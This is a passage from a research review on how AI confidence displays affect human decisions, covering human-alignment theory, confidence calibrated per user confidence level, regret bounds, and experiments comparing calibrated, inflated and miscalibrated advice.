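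If the MAE is zero, some monotone policy is optimal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove a limit on the loss when alignment is imperfect. If no violation exceeds α, apart from a small share of cases that the definition allows one to set aside, then the best monotone policy falls short of the best policy by at most

α × (cost of missed treatment + 1.5 × cost of needless treatment)

For plain accuracy, where both costs are 1, the limit on the loss is 2.5α, so a violation of 0.04 can reduce accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. For larger violations, the limit is too loose to be informative. In the drug example, the violation is 0.6, which gives a limit of 150 percentage points, while the actual loss is 10.

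*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up card-game experiment in which the MAE ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 across groups, which puts the upper limit on the loss between 15 and 50 points. Only this limit is proportional to the MAE, although the article describes the loss itself that way. With a cut-off of 20%, the drug example has the same MAE of 0.6 but no loss.

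Alignment also simplifies the best policy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* proves that, with perfect alignment, a person needs only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of their own confidence. A doctor might treat when the AI's confidence is at least 40% if they are optimistic, but only when it is at least 60% if they are pessimistic. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, the person has to learn four thresholds instead of the right decision for each of forty combinations.

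Alignment also reduces regret, the total payoff lost while learning over T decisions. Without alignment, the worst-case regret of any learning method grows at least in proportion to √(|H| · |B| · T), where |H| is the number of confidence levels for the person and |B| is the number for the AI. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(|H| · T · log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI levels. The proof assumes that the person always finds out the outcome, but a doctor who withholds a drug often never learns whether it would have helped.

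### Calibrating at each level of the user's confidence

A display can be both calibrated in the ordinary sense and perfectly aligned. If the true chances in the four groups were 30%, 50%, 50% and 70%, displays of 40% and 60% would be calibrated, and the true chance would never fall as either opinion became more favourable. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee alignment, but a system designer can ensure it by calibrating the display separately at each level of the user's confidence.

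This is a form of multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed as protection against discrimination. A model that predicts loan repayment may be calibrated over all applicants but systematically underestimate how likely one group is to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within each group as well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead define the groups by the decision-maker's confidence.

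To see why this produces alignment, suppose that the true chance is within 2.5 percentage points of the displayed one at every level of H. If a pessimistic doctor sees 60% and an optimistic one sees 65%, the drug helps at most 62.5% of the first doctor's patients and at least 62.5% of the second's, so the order is right. If both doctors see 60%, the true chances can be in the wrong order, but by no more than 5 points. In general, if the error at each level of H is at most α/2, the alignment violation is at most α. With perfect calibration at each level, the displayed number equals the true chance, so a higher number always means a higher chance.

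In the drug example, the system would ask for the doctor's confidence first and then show 10%, 70%, 90% or 30%. The rule "treat above 50%" is monotone and gives the right decision for 80% of patients, the same share as the best policy did before.

### How this differs from inflating the number

The fitted number remains accurate for the person who sees it, unlike an inflated one. For example, the drug helps 90% of the patients for whom a pessimistic doctor sees 90%.

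Inflation also can't solve the problem in the drug example. Any curve that treats all users alike can only move the two displayed values, swap their order or merge them. If the order stays the same, a monotone doctor has the same six policies and still gets at most 70% right. The doctor gets at most 60% right if the curve swaps the values and at most 50% if it merges them. An order-preserving curve also leaves the MAE unchanged, because alignment depends only on which displayed value is higher. An aligned display would stay aligned after inflation but lose its calibration, which is why Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask for both properties together.

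The fitted display, unlike an inflated one, adds information. The AUC, which here measures how well a display separates patients the drug would help from the rest, is 0.60 for the ordinary display and any inflated version of it, and 0.85 for the fitted display.

How much the fitted number helps users depends on what they already know. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* measures the information gain from an extra signal as the improvement in a rational decision-maker's expected payoff. A doctor who knows the true chances for all four groups gains nothing from seeing the fitted number instead of the ordinary one, because the doctor could work it out from H and B. For everyone else, the fitted number adds information about what happened to earlier patients with the same combination.

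### Where the assumptions could fail

The guarantee covers the best monotone policy available, and users may follow a worse one. A perfectly fitted number already includes the user's own opinion, so the user should act on the number alone. People used to weighing advice against their own view may count that view twice. Suppose the doctor reads "low" as 20% and "high" as 80%, and averages this with the fitted number. For patients with both signs, the average of 80% and 30% is 55%, so the doctor treats them. The other three decisions stay the same, and accuracy drops back to 70%, which is what the ordinary display allowed. To prevent this, the screen would need a note saying that the number already takes the doctor's opinion into account.

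If the number includes the doctor's opinion, the system could apply the 50% threshold without the doctor. The doctor would still supply H and choose the cut-off, which may depend on how a particular patient feels about side effects. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez intend the method to support a human decision, but their theory gives little reason for the doctor to make the final choice once the cut-off is set.

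Some users may not be monotone. In the 2025 card game, people were monotone on average, but each played too few rounds to show whether any one person was. Li and Steyvers' estimates from their coloured-dots experiment imply that about a third of people initially took higher AI confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. An aligned display would work against anyone who kept reading it that way.

The method also requires the user to report H consistently, but H does not have to be calibrated. This helps because, as Nalisnick and colleagues note, people are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence. "Low" and "high" serve as labels for groups of cases, so they can be badly wrong as probabilities as long as the user always means the same thing by them.

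Misreporting changes that meaning. Suppose the doctor wants to look decisive and reports high confidence for half the patients they feel pessimistic about. The system still shows 70% and 30% for the patients reported as "high", but the drug actually helps 50% of those shown either number. The doctor is then right for only 60% of all patients when following the 50% threshold. They could still have reached 70% with the ordinary display, which does not use the report.

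The same could happen without dishonesty if people's confidence changes as they use the system. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's self-confidence moves toward the confidence an AI displays. If it does, a display fitted to last year's reports may no longer be calibrated for this year's and need refitting.

Treating H as a few levels is easier to defend. Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016) found in *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* that a model with two or three confidence levels predicted nine people's behaviour better than one in which confidence followed the full range of probabilities. Using fewer levels also leaves more past cases in each. However, reversals can reappear within a level if it combines patients whom the doctor privately distinguishes.

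The restriction to two outcomes matters more because, with three possible diagnoses, a case can move toward one and away from another at the same time, so "more confident" no longer has a single direction. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect the theory can be extended, but the conditions for sensible preferences would have to change. Reported confidence is also harder to interpret. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* finds that, when people choose among several options, their confidence does not simply follow the probability that their choice is right.

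*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that avoids some of these limits by having the person and the AI exchange opinions over several rounds. The AI's predictions stay calibrated for each combination of its prediction and the person's latest reply. The outcome can have many dimensions, and the person can reply with the action they would take, such as ordering a scan, instead of a probability. If the person's replies meet a matching calibration condition, the two nearly always reach approximate agreement, and their final predictions are more accurate than either's first ones.

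The guarantee on speed is weak, though, because agreement on a single probability to within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases may take up to 1,000 rounds. The person's replies must also be calibrated given what the AI last showed, which is stricter than any condition Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez place on the person.

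## Building and testing confidence fitted to the user's own confidence

Calibrating the display separately at each level of the user's confidence prevents reversals like the one in the drug example, where patients with both signs benefited less often than patients with only one. Building such a display requires records of earlier cases that include the user's confidence before any advice, the AI's score and the outcome. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adapted a standard calibration method, uniform-mass binning, for this purpose and later tested it in an online card game.

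### From past cases to a displayed number

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 past X-rays. Before seeing the AI's score for each one, a doctor rated their confidence that the patient had a certain lung condition as very low, low, high or very high. The system first separates the X-rays by rating. If 500 of them have a "low" rating, it sorts those 500 by the AI's score, cuts them into five bins of 100 and counts how many patients in each bin had the condition:

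| AI's score | Past patients rated "low" | Had the condition | Number to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 21% | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 21% to 38% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 38% to 52% | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 52% to 70% | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| Above 70% | 100 | 68 | 68% |

When a doctor rates a new patient's X-ray "low" and the AI's score is 60%, the screen shows 41%. The system builds a separate table for each rating without changing the AI itself, so a doctor who rated the same X-ray "high" might see 75%.

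The bins contain equal numbers of cases because bins of equal width, such as 0% to 20%, could be almost empty. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also describe an older multicalibration algorithm that corrects the numbers for one group after another until all of them are close enough. Simple binning is enough here because each case has only one confidence rating, so the groups never overlap. Binning does lose some detail, since the screen shows 41% for every "low" patient with a score between 52% and 70%.

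### What it costs in data and time

With 100 patients in a bin, a displayed 41% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 patients per bin, or 8,000 X-rays for four ratings with five bins each. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the display meets their standard for both calibration and alignment, to within a tolerance α, once the number of past cases is of the order of

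|H| / (α²λγ) × log(|H| / (λξ))

Here |H| is the number of confidence levels, λ is one divided by the number of bins, γ is the share of cases at the rarest level and ξ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of equally common confidence levels also quadruples it, because there are twice as many groups and each is half as common. Rare ratings require especially large datasets. If doctors choose "very high" for only 2% of patients, the hospital needs 25,000 X-rays to fill five bins of 100 for that rating.

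For the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 302 people just to supply this data. After excluding 42, they had about 6,240 rounds to estimate 20 numbers, or roughly 312 rounds per number. They could also use the exact share of red cards in each pile instead of the colour of the card drawn, which made the estimates more precise. A hospital learns only whether a patient had the condition, not how likely it was, so it would need more cases for the same precision. If its records contain no confidence ratings, it would have to collect them before fitting anything.

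The user must also give a rating for every new case. If that takes five seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 images a day spends about eight minutes a day on the ratings. The radiologist also has to form an opinion before seeing any advice, which may be the larger drawback because the AI then cannot save them time on easy images.

### When users report their confidence badly

The previous section showed that the system's numbers become wrong if a doctor starts exaggerating after it has been fitted. Random slips can make the numbers less useful even when they stay calibrated. Suppose the doctor in the drug example clicks the wrong confidence level one time in five, both while the system collects its data and afterwards. The four displayed numbers move toward the middle, from 10%, 70%, 90% and 30% to 22%, 58%, 78% and 42%. They still match what happened to patients after each click, but a doctor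 who treats whenever the number is above 50% is now right for 68% of patients instead of 80%. That is slightly worse than the 70% that was possible with the ordinary display. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* also lists noisy reports as a problem, both for fitting a display and for checking whether it is aligned.

Combining data from several users can give misleading results if they mean different things by the same rating. Suppose half of all "high" ratings come from a cautious doctor, whose "high" patients have the condition 90% of the time, and half from a bolder doctor, whose "high" patients have it 50% of the time. A system fitted to both would show an average of 70%, which is wrong for each of them. Separate tables for each doctor would solve this, but each doctor would have to supply thousands of cases. *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)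 proves the related result that neither calibration nor human-alignment guarantees equally good decisions for groups of users whose confidence departs from the true likelihood to different degrees.

The method also depends on the user reporting their confidence once, before the advice appears. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) examines a person and an AI taking turns to refine a shortlist of possible answers. In a single round, the AI's output cannot affect what the person has already proposed, so calibration on past data remains valid. Over several rounds, the person reacts to the AI's earlier output, and this calibration no longer works. The same problem would arise if a doctor could change their reported confidence from "low" to "high" after seeing the advice.

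### The 2023 reanalysis

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in data published by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, which contained 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on the art, cities, sarcasm and census tasks. To keep conditions similar, they used only American participants who had read that the advice was 80% accurate, which left 15,063 predictions by 471 people. They divided people's initial confidence into three levels and the AI's into eight, and compared how often the outcome occurred in each of the 24 combinations.

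The table shows the maximum alignment error (MAE) for each task, where zero means perfect alignment. It also shows how well people's confidence, the AI's confidence and people's confidence after advice separated the two possible outcomes, measured by the AUC:

| Task | MAE | People alone, AUC | AI alone, AUC | People with AI, AUC | People with AI compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
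| Cities | 0.013 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.847 | +0.003 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.727 | 0.867 | 0.820 | −0.047 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.865 | −0.034 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.799 | −0.001 |

Cities, the best-aligned task, was the only one on which people with advice did better than the AI alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez see this as support for their theory, but the lead was tiny, and the other three tasks do not follow the expected order. Assisted people nearly matched the AI on Census, the worst-aligned task, and fell furthest behind it on Art, the second-best aligned.

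Even a clear pattern across four tasks could not show that alignment caused it, because judging paintings and judging incomes differ in many other ways. For instance, the Cities task also had the lowest expected calibration error and the Census task the highest. The researchers ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution, and say that only an experiment that varies alignment within one task could show whether alignment is the cause.

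The alignment errors are also uncertain. Each task had only about 32 questions, so one or two confidently wrong AI answers could produce a large reversal. The errors also depend on the choice of bins. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* uses four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence on the same data, and the MAE becomes 0.065 for Cities, 0.108 for Art, 0.130 for Sarcasm and 0.673 for Census. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the error for Census more than doubles and that for Sarcasm falls by almost half.

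The reanalysis gives better support to the theory's assumption that users follow a monotone policy. At every level of initial confidence, people raised their estimate of an outcome more when the AI was more confident in it. They did so even on tasks where higher AI confidence did not always mean a higher chance, so they apparently took the AI's confidence at face value.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

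The 2025 experiment used a game that let the researchers control alignment. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence from 0 to 100 that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise both answers. At the end of the round, they saw the card and won or lost a point, worth £0.12.

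The AI's confidence was calibrated by design. Each of its 12 possible values appeared with two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the value implied and the other with fewer by the same number. For example, if the AI showed 46%, the two piles might have 36 and 24 red cards out of 65, or 55% and 37%, so the AI was right on average across both. Participants read that the AI saw the whole pile but could make unknown errors. In fact, its confidence value carried about as much information as a sample of 13 cards, less than the 21 the participants saw.

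Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez changed the alignment by biasing which 21 cards appeared. One group saw a fair sample. In a second, the bias exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. If the pile was redder than the AI's number implied, each red card was four times as likely to appear as each black one. In a third group, the bias worked the other way and could make the redder pile look blacker. A fourth group had the same bias as the third, but the AI's number came from the binning method.

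This table shows roughly how many of the 21 visible cards would be red for the two piles in the example, along with the MAE measured in each group:

| Group | Pile with 36 red cards | Pile with 24 red cards | People analysed | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 12 | 8 | 79 | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated | 17 | 3 | 85 | 0.10 |
| Reversed | 6 | 13 | 85 | 0.20 |
| Reversed, fitted display | 6 | 13 | 91 | 0.12 |

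In the reversed group, people would feel more confident of red for the pile with fewer red cards, even though the AI's number was 46% for both piles, which violates human-alignment. The study recruited 703 participants, including those who supplied the calibration data. The group sizes in the table exclude 61 people whose stated confidence was unusual in at least two of three simple test rounds.

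### Most of the differences came from the cards

The main measure was how often participants' final guess was optimal, meaning it matched the majority colour of the pile. This is a better measure than points because an optimal guess can still lose through bad luck. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the rate separately for rounds in which the first guess was optimal and rounds in which it was not.

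Participants in the fair and exaggerated groups switched to the optimal colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the reversed group when their first guess was not optimal, and kept an optimal first guess 1 or 2 points less often. The first difference is large and statistically convincing, but all three groups had the same AI display. The groups saw different cards, so the AI could correct different kinds of mistake.

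In the example, a participant in the reversed group sees 6 red cards out of 21 and guesses black, although most of the pile is red. The AI's 46% also points to black, so it confirms the mistake. A participant in the exaggerated group has a pile with 30 red cards out of 65, but about 15 of the 21 visible cards are red, so the participant wrongly guesses red. The AI's 38% correctly points to black. The AI disagreed with first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave people more opportunities to correct themselves. The comparison therefore shows that advice helps more when it contradicts people's mistakes, but not that changing the display for a fixed set of cases would produce a similar gain.

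Calibration cannot explain the difference, because the reversed group had the best-calibrated display of the three groups but benefited least from it when the display was wrong. According to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the expected calibration error was 0.036 in the reversed group, 0.055 in the fair group and 0.090 in the exaggerated group.

### The comparison that changed the display

Only the two reversed groups show the effect of changing the displayed confidence without changing the cases. Fitting the display to people's confidence lowered the MAE from 0.20 to 0.12 and barely changed the calibration error (0.036 to 0.033). The share of optimal final guesses rose by about 0.02, whether or not the first guess had been optimal. That is one more optimal guess every 50 rounds, or roughly every two games.

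The evidence that the fitted display did better is strong only for rounds in which the person's first guess was already optimal. In those rounds, the odds that it did better were more than 100 to 1 under the statistical model. In rounds where people needed correcting, the odds were 2.59 to 1, a probability of about 72%. The fitted display therefore appears to have helped mainly because people abandoned fewer good guesses when using it.

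Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a display with less remaining misalignment to have a larger effect, and they hope to reduce the misalignment with finer bins or more data. The instructions may also have reduced the effect. Every group read the same description of the AI, so participants with the fitted display didn't know that the number was already adjusted for their own confidence, and some may have counted their own view twice.

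It is also unclear whether alignment caused the gain. A fitted number adds information about earlier rounds, which might help even if the display were no better aligned. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment comparing two displays that are equally informative but differ in alignment.

The theory's explanation fits the game poorly. According to the theory, misalignment limits how well a person with a monotone policy can do. But when the researchers calculated the accuracy of the best monotone policy in each group, it barely differed between groups, while people's actual accuracy differed more. Most of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from people using policies worse than the best monotone one.

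### How alignment could make the best policy easier to learn

People might use poor policies because good ones are hard to find by trial and error. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (May 2026) analyzes this difficulty mathematically. As the previous section explained, a user with a perfectly aligned display needs to learn only one threshold for each level of their own confidence, instead of an action for every combination of their confidence and the AI's.

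Thresholds are faster to learn because each case provides evidence about all of them. Suppose a doctor feels pessimistic, the AI shows 60% and the drug turns out to help. Every threshold below 60% would have correctly led the doctor to treat this patient, and every other threshold would have led to a mistake. The learning method in the paper scores every threshold this way on each case and always uses the one with the best record so far. Someone who learns each pair separately would learn from this case only about pessimistic ratings combined with an AI confidence of exactly 60%.

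Without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(|H| · |B| · T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels and T is the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, the threshold method keeps regret to the order of √(|H| · T · log T), regardless of the number of AI levels. If there are few human levels relative to log T, the bound no longer depends on their number either and becomes √(T · log T).

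The benefit of alignment depends on how many confidence levels the AI can display. For 1,000 decisions and four levels of human confidence, the first formula gives 200 with ten AI levels and 632 with a hundred, while the second gives 166 in both cases. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures don't predict actual losses, but they suggest that alignment reduces the learning needed only slightly when the display has ten levels and much more when it shows whole percentages.

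If the displayed AI confidence were fitted perfectly to the user's own confidence, the same cut-off would apply at every level of user confidence. Users who trusted the displayed number enough to act on it alone would then have no thresholds to learn.

The paper's experiments ran learning algorithms on human confidence ratings, AI numbers and outcomes already collected from the card game and the four tasks in the 2023 reanalysis, presented in 100 random orders. On every task except Census, the threshold method and two established algorithms that also assume alignment had lower regret than an algorithm that learned each pair separately.

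None of these datasets was perfectly aligned, but the threshold method needs only a weaker condition, that the true chance rises with the AI's confidence at each level of the person's confidence. This roughly held nearly everywhere except on Census. It also held well enough in the reversed card group, where the AI's display was unfitted and the MAE was 0.20, so the faster learning there did not require a fitted display. The algorithms remembered every earlier outcome and rescored every threshold after each case, which people may not be able to do.

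## Experiments in which miscalibrated confidence made decisions worse

The bolder display in the painting study improved people's answers, but in later experiments overconfident advice made them worse. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also tested underconfident advice and, in a second experiment, told participants that the AI's confidence was wrong.

### Ten points too high or too low

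Li and colleagues asked 126 people to guess whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, participants saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own. The AI was right on 70% of the photos, while people without help were right on 65.1%. The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to each of three groups, which saw confidence averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. The number for a single photo was within 15 points of the group's average. Everyone completed ten practice photos and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

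| Display | Average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Misuse means switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and disuse means not switching to it when it is right. The disuse rates look high because they appear to include photos on which the participant already agreed with the AI and so could not switch.

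All three displays helped, but the two miscalibrated ones helped significantly less. Overconfidence reduced the gain by 4.7 points, or between one and two photos out of 30. People switched answers more often with the overconfident display but rejected right advice as often as with the calibrated one, so most of the additional switches must have been to wrong answers. With the underconfident display, people followed wrong advice about as often as with the calibrated one and rejected right advice more often.

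When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident AI answered correctly. Most thought its confidence was about right. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) also found that people who saw an AI's confidence were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident than when its confidence was appropriate.

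Li and colleagues called a display calibrated if its average confidence matched the AI's overall accuracy. This is weaker than calibration at every confidence level, since advice marked 80% could still have been right more or less than 80% of the time. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of raising or lowering average confidence.

### Telling people about the miscalibration

Another 126 people took part in the second experiment. Before the practice photos, they read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example of what this meant. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photos.

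This time, about three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved:

| Display | Switched to the AI's answer | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy | Gain without the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
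| Overconfident | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points | 7.2 points |

People who knew the AI was overconfident followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Their trust in the accuracy of its answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill.

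The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would get 60%, which is below the accuracy of people working alone, and could reasonably ignore the advice. However, participants also saw the AI's accuracy after the practice photos, which should have limited this mistake. The wording also can't explain why people with the underconfident AI switched only slightly more often than those without a warning, since their example implied that the AI was much better than it appeared.

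### When the confidence is wrong about a single answer

Fregosi and colleagues reported a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a scripted AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, people had solved only about 26% of the puzzles on their own.

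All participants saw the same mixture of advice. Fregosi and colleagues classed the advice as calibrated on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated on seven, where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. On the remaining five, the AI had medium confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

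This definition differs from the usual one, in which calibration describes how often advice is right over many cases. Suppose an AI shows "high" confidence, meaning 80%, on ten puzzles and gets eight right. It shows "low" confidence, meaning 30%, on ten others and gets three right. The AI is perfectly calibrated, but Fregosi and colleagues would count its two high-confidence mistakes and three low-confidence right answers as miscalibrated. The 18-point difference therefore measures the harm done by high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones, which is a failure of discrimination rather than of calibration.

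The researchers' bias scores support this reading, since people were more likely to follow a wrong answer when the AI seemed sure of it. The score for automation bias compares how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it, and a score of 1 means both are equally common. The score was 0.46 for both miscalibrated advice and high-confidence advice, because wrong advice counted as miscalibrated only when its confidence was high. It was 0.14 for both calibrated advice and low-confidence advice.

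High confidence also made people more willing to accept correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with a conservatism bias score, which compares how often people whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. The score was 5.96 when confidence was low and 0.53 when it was high. The AI was right on half the puzzles, far more often than the people it advised, so always showing high confidence might have helped them on average, as it did in the painting study. The experiment did not test this.

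Participants' ratings of how useful the advice was depended more on how confident the AI seemed than on whether its confidence was calibrated. On a four-point scale, they rated calibrated advice at 2.21 and miscalibrated advice at 2.09. The difference between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was about five times as large.

All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same confidence attached to each. If the puzzles in the miscalibrated set were harder, or fewer of them came with correct advice, part of the difference in accuracy would not be due to confidence. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that future studies randomise the order and assign calibration probabilistically.

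### Showing confidence for a weak or a strong AI

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, examined whether to show people an AI's confidence. Their 135 participants sorted images distorted by visual noise into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person classified 192 images, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer. For the rest, darker shades of green marked the categories in which the AI was more confident. Everyone saw the right answer after each image.

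| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About equal | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, these changes in odds would reduce accuracy to about 70% with the worst classifier and raise it to about 77% with the best. Showing confidence also made people switch to the worst classifier's answer more often and to the best classifier's answer less often. Accuracy still rose with the best classifier, so the confidence apparently helped people choose when to switch.

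The worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, so its confidence may have misled people regardless of its accuracy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two causes. The shaded display also revealed the AI's alternative answers, so the displays differed in more than confidence. The experiment shows that displaying an AI's confidence can lower accuracy even when people get feedback after every decision, but it does not directly test inflation because the researchers did not distort any confidence values.

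### Comparing the studies

The table lists these experiments alongside the 2022 study of deliberately inflated confidence. The last row shows the blood-cell experiment, in which an underconfident AI improved people's later judgements.

| Study | More accurate before advice | Change to the confidence | Feedback | What the researchers told users | Outcome scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | AI, by 5 to 26 points | Raised by a curve optimised for users | None | The AI was right about 80% of the time | Final accuracy and confidence in the right answer; both rose |
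| Li and colleagues, first experiment | AI, by 5 points | Arbitrary, 10 points up or down | None | An AI would assist them | Final accuracy; smaller gain than with calibrated advice |
| Li and colleagues, second experiment | AI, by 5 points | Arbitrary, 10 points up or down | During practice only | Whether the AI was under- or overconfident | Final accuracy; smaller gain than with calibrated advice |
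| Fregosi and colleagues | AI, by about 24 points | Arbitrary labels on scripted answers | None reported | Nothing about calibration | Final accuracy, reliance and usefulness; all lower on miscalibrated puzzles |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | People, neither or AI | None; each classifier's own confidence | After every image | How to read the colour scale | Final accuracy and switching; effect depended on the classifier |
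| *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* | AI, by about 25 points | Underconfident, but not optimised for users | Only before people saw the AI | Half of the cells would be cancerous | Calibration without the AI; improved |

The sharpest conflict is between the results of Vodrahalli and colleagues and those of the first experiment by Li and colleagues. Both studies used photos of American cities, and Li and colleagues took some of theirs from Vodrahalli and colleagues' published collection. The distortions were also similar in size. Li and colleagues raised the average displayed confidence from 70% to 80%, the same change that Stanford's account of the 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues gives as an example. Neither experiment provided feedback, so that can't explain the different results either.

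### Which explanations the data support

The best-supported explanation is how much more accurate the AI was than its users. On the Cities task in 2022, the AI was right on 87.5% of photos and people on 70.7%, a lead of 17 points compared with 5 points in the later study. If the AI and the person make unrelated mistakes, then when they disagree and one of them is right, it would be the AI in about 74% of cases with the 2022 figures, but in only 56% with the later ones. If a bolder display led people to switch to the AI's answer in 100 of these cases, chosen at random, they would gain about 49 right answers overall in the first study and about 11 in the second. The results of Tejeda Lemus and colleagues fit this pattern, as does the larger benefit in 2022 on the tasks with the most accurate advice.

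The AI's smaller lead in accuracy explains why inflating its confidence would help less, but not why it did harm. On these figures, additional switches made at random would still have raised accuracy slightly in the later study, but participants lost accuracy because so many of their switches were to wrong answers. The AI in that study may have made more of its mistakes on easy photos. The 2022 advice came from averaging other people's answers, so it was usually wrong on photos that most people also got wrong. Li and colleagues set their AI's answers in advance, and if it was wrong on easy photos, its inflated confidence would have led participants to abandon more right answers. This is conjecture, because they do not report how difficult those photos were.

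The conflict may not be due to optimisation, even though Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their curve to people's behaviour and Li and colleagues simply added ten points. In the small four-display painting experiment, the constant markers did about as well as the fitted curve, so there is no sign that careful fitting produced the benefit.

The 2022 participants had also read an accuracy figure that was too low for paintings and cities, whereas Li and colleagues gave no accuracy figure in their first experiment. That difference may explain part of the conflict, but neither study tested it.

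Nalisnick and colleagues instead use the theory of human-alignment to explain why calibration may fail to help. The theory could explain why the honest display in 2022 was not ideal, but not why the more confident one was better, because an order-preserving curve cannot improve alignment.

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. The strongest result in 2022 was that people became more confident in right answers, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 points in the British test of the Cities task. A small gain with a much better AI is compatible with a loss of 4.7 points with a slightly better one.

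### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared calibrated, inflated and user-conditioned displays on the same task, with an AI that was better than some users and worse than others. The noisy-image task used by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues would suit such a test if it were simplified to two choices, such as cat or dog. Researchers could train one classifier to be about ten percentage points more accurate than the average person and another about ten points less accurate. Calibrating both beforehand would separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration error.

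Each classifier would advise three groups. The first would see its calibrated confidence, the second would see that confidence inflated by a curve fitted to earlier participants, and the third would see a number calibrated separately for each level of the user's own confidence. All participants would report their own confidence before seeing the advice, so the groups would differ only in the confidence display.

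To isolate the effect of inflated confidence, researchers would also have to give all three groups the same AI answers and change only the displayed confidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did not do this with its simulated AI. Its calibrated assistant draws a confidence between 50% and 95% and then gives the right answer with that probability. Its overconfident assistant draws the displayed confidence in the same way but is right less often. When it shows 80%, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 65%, compared with 72.5% for the calibrated assistant.

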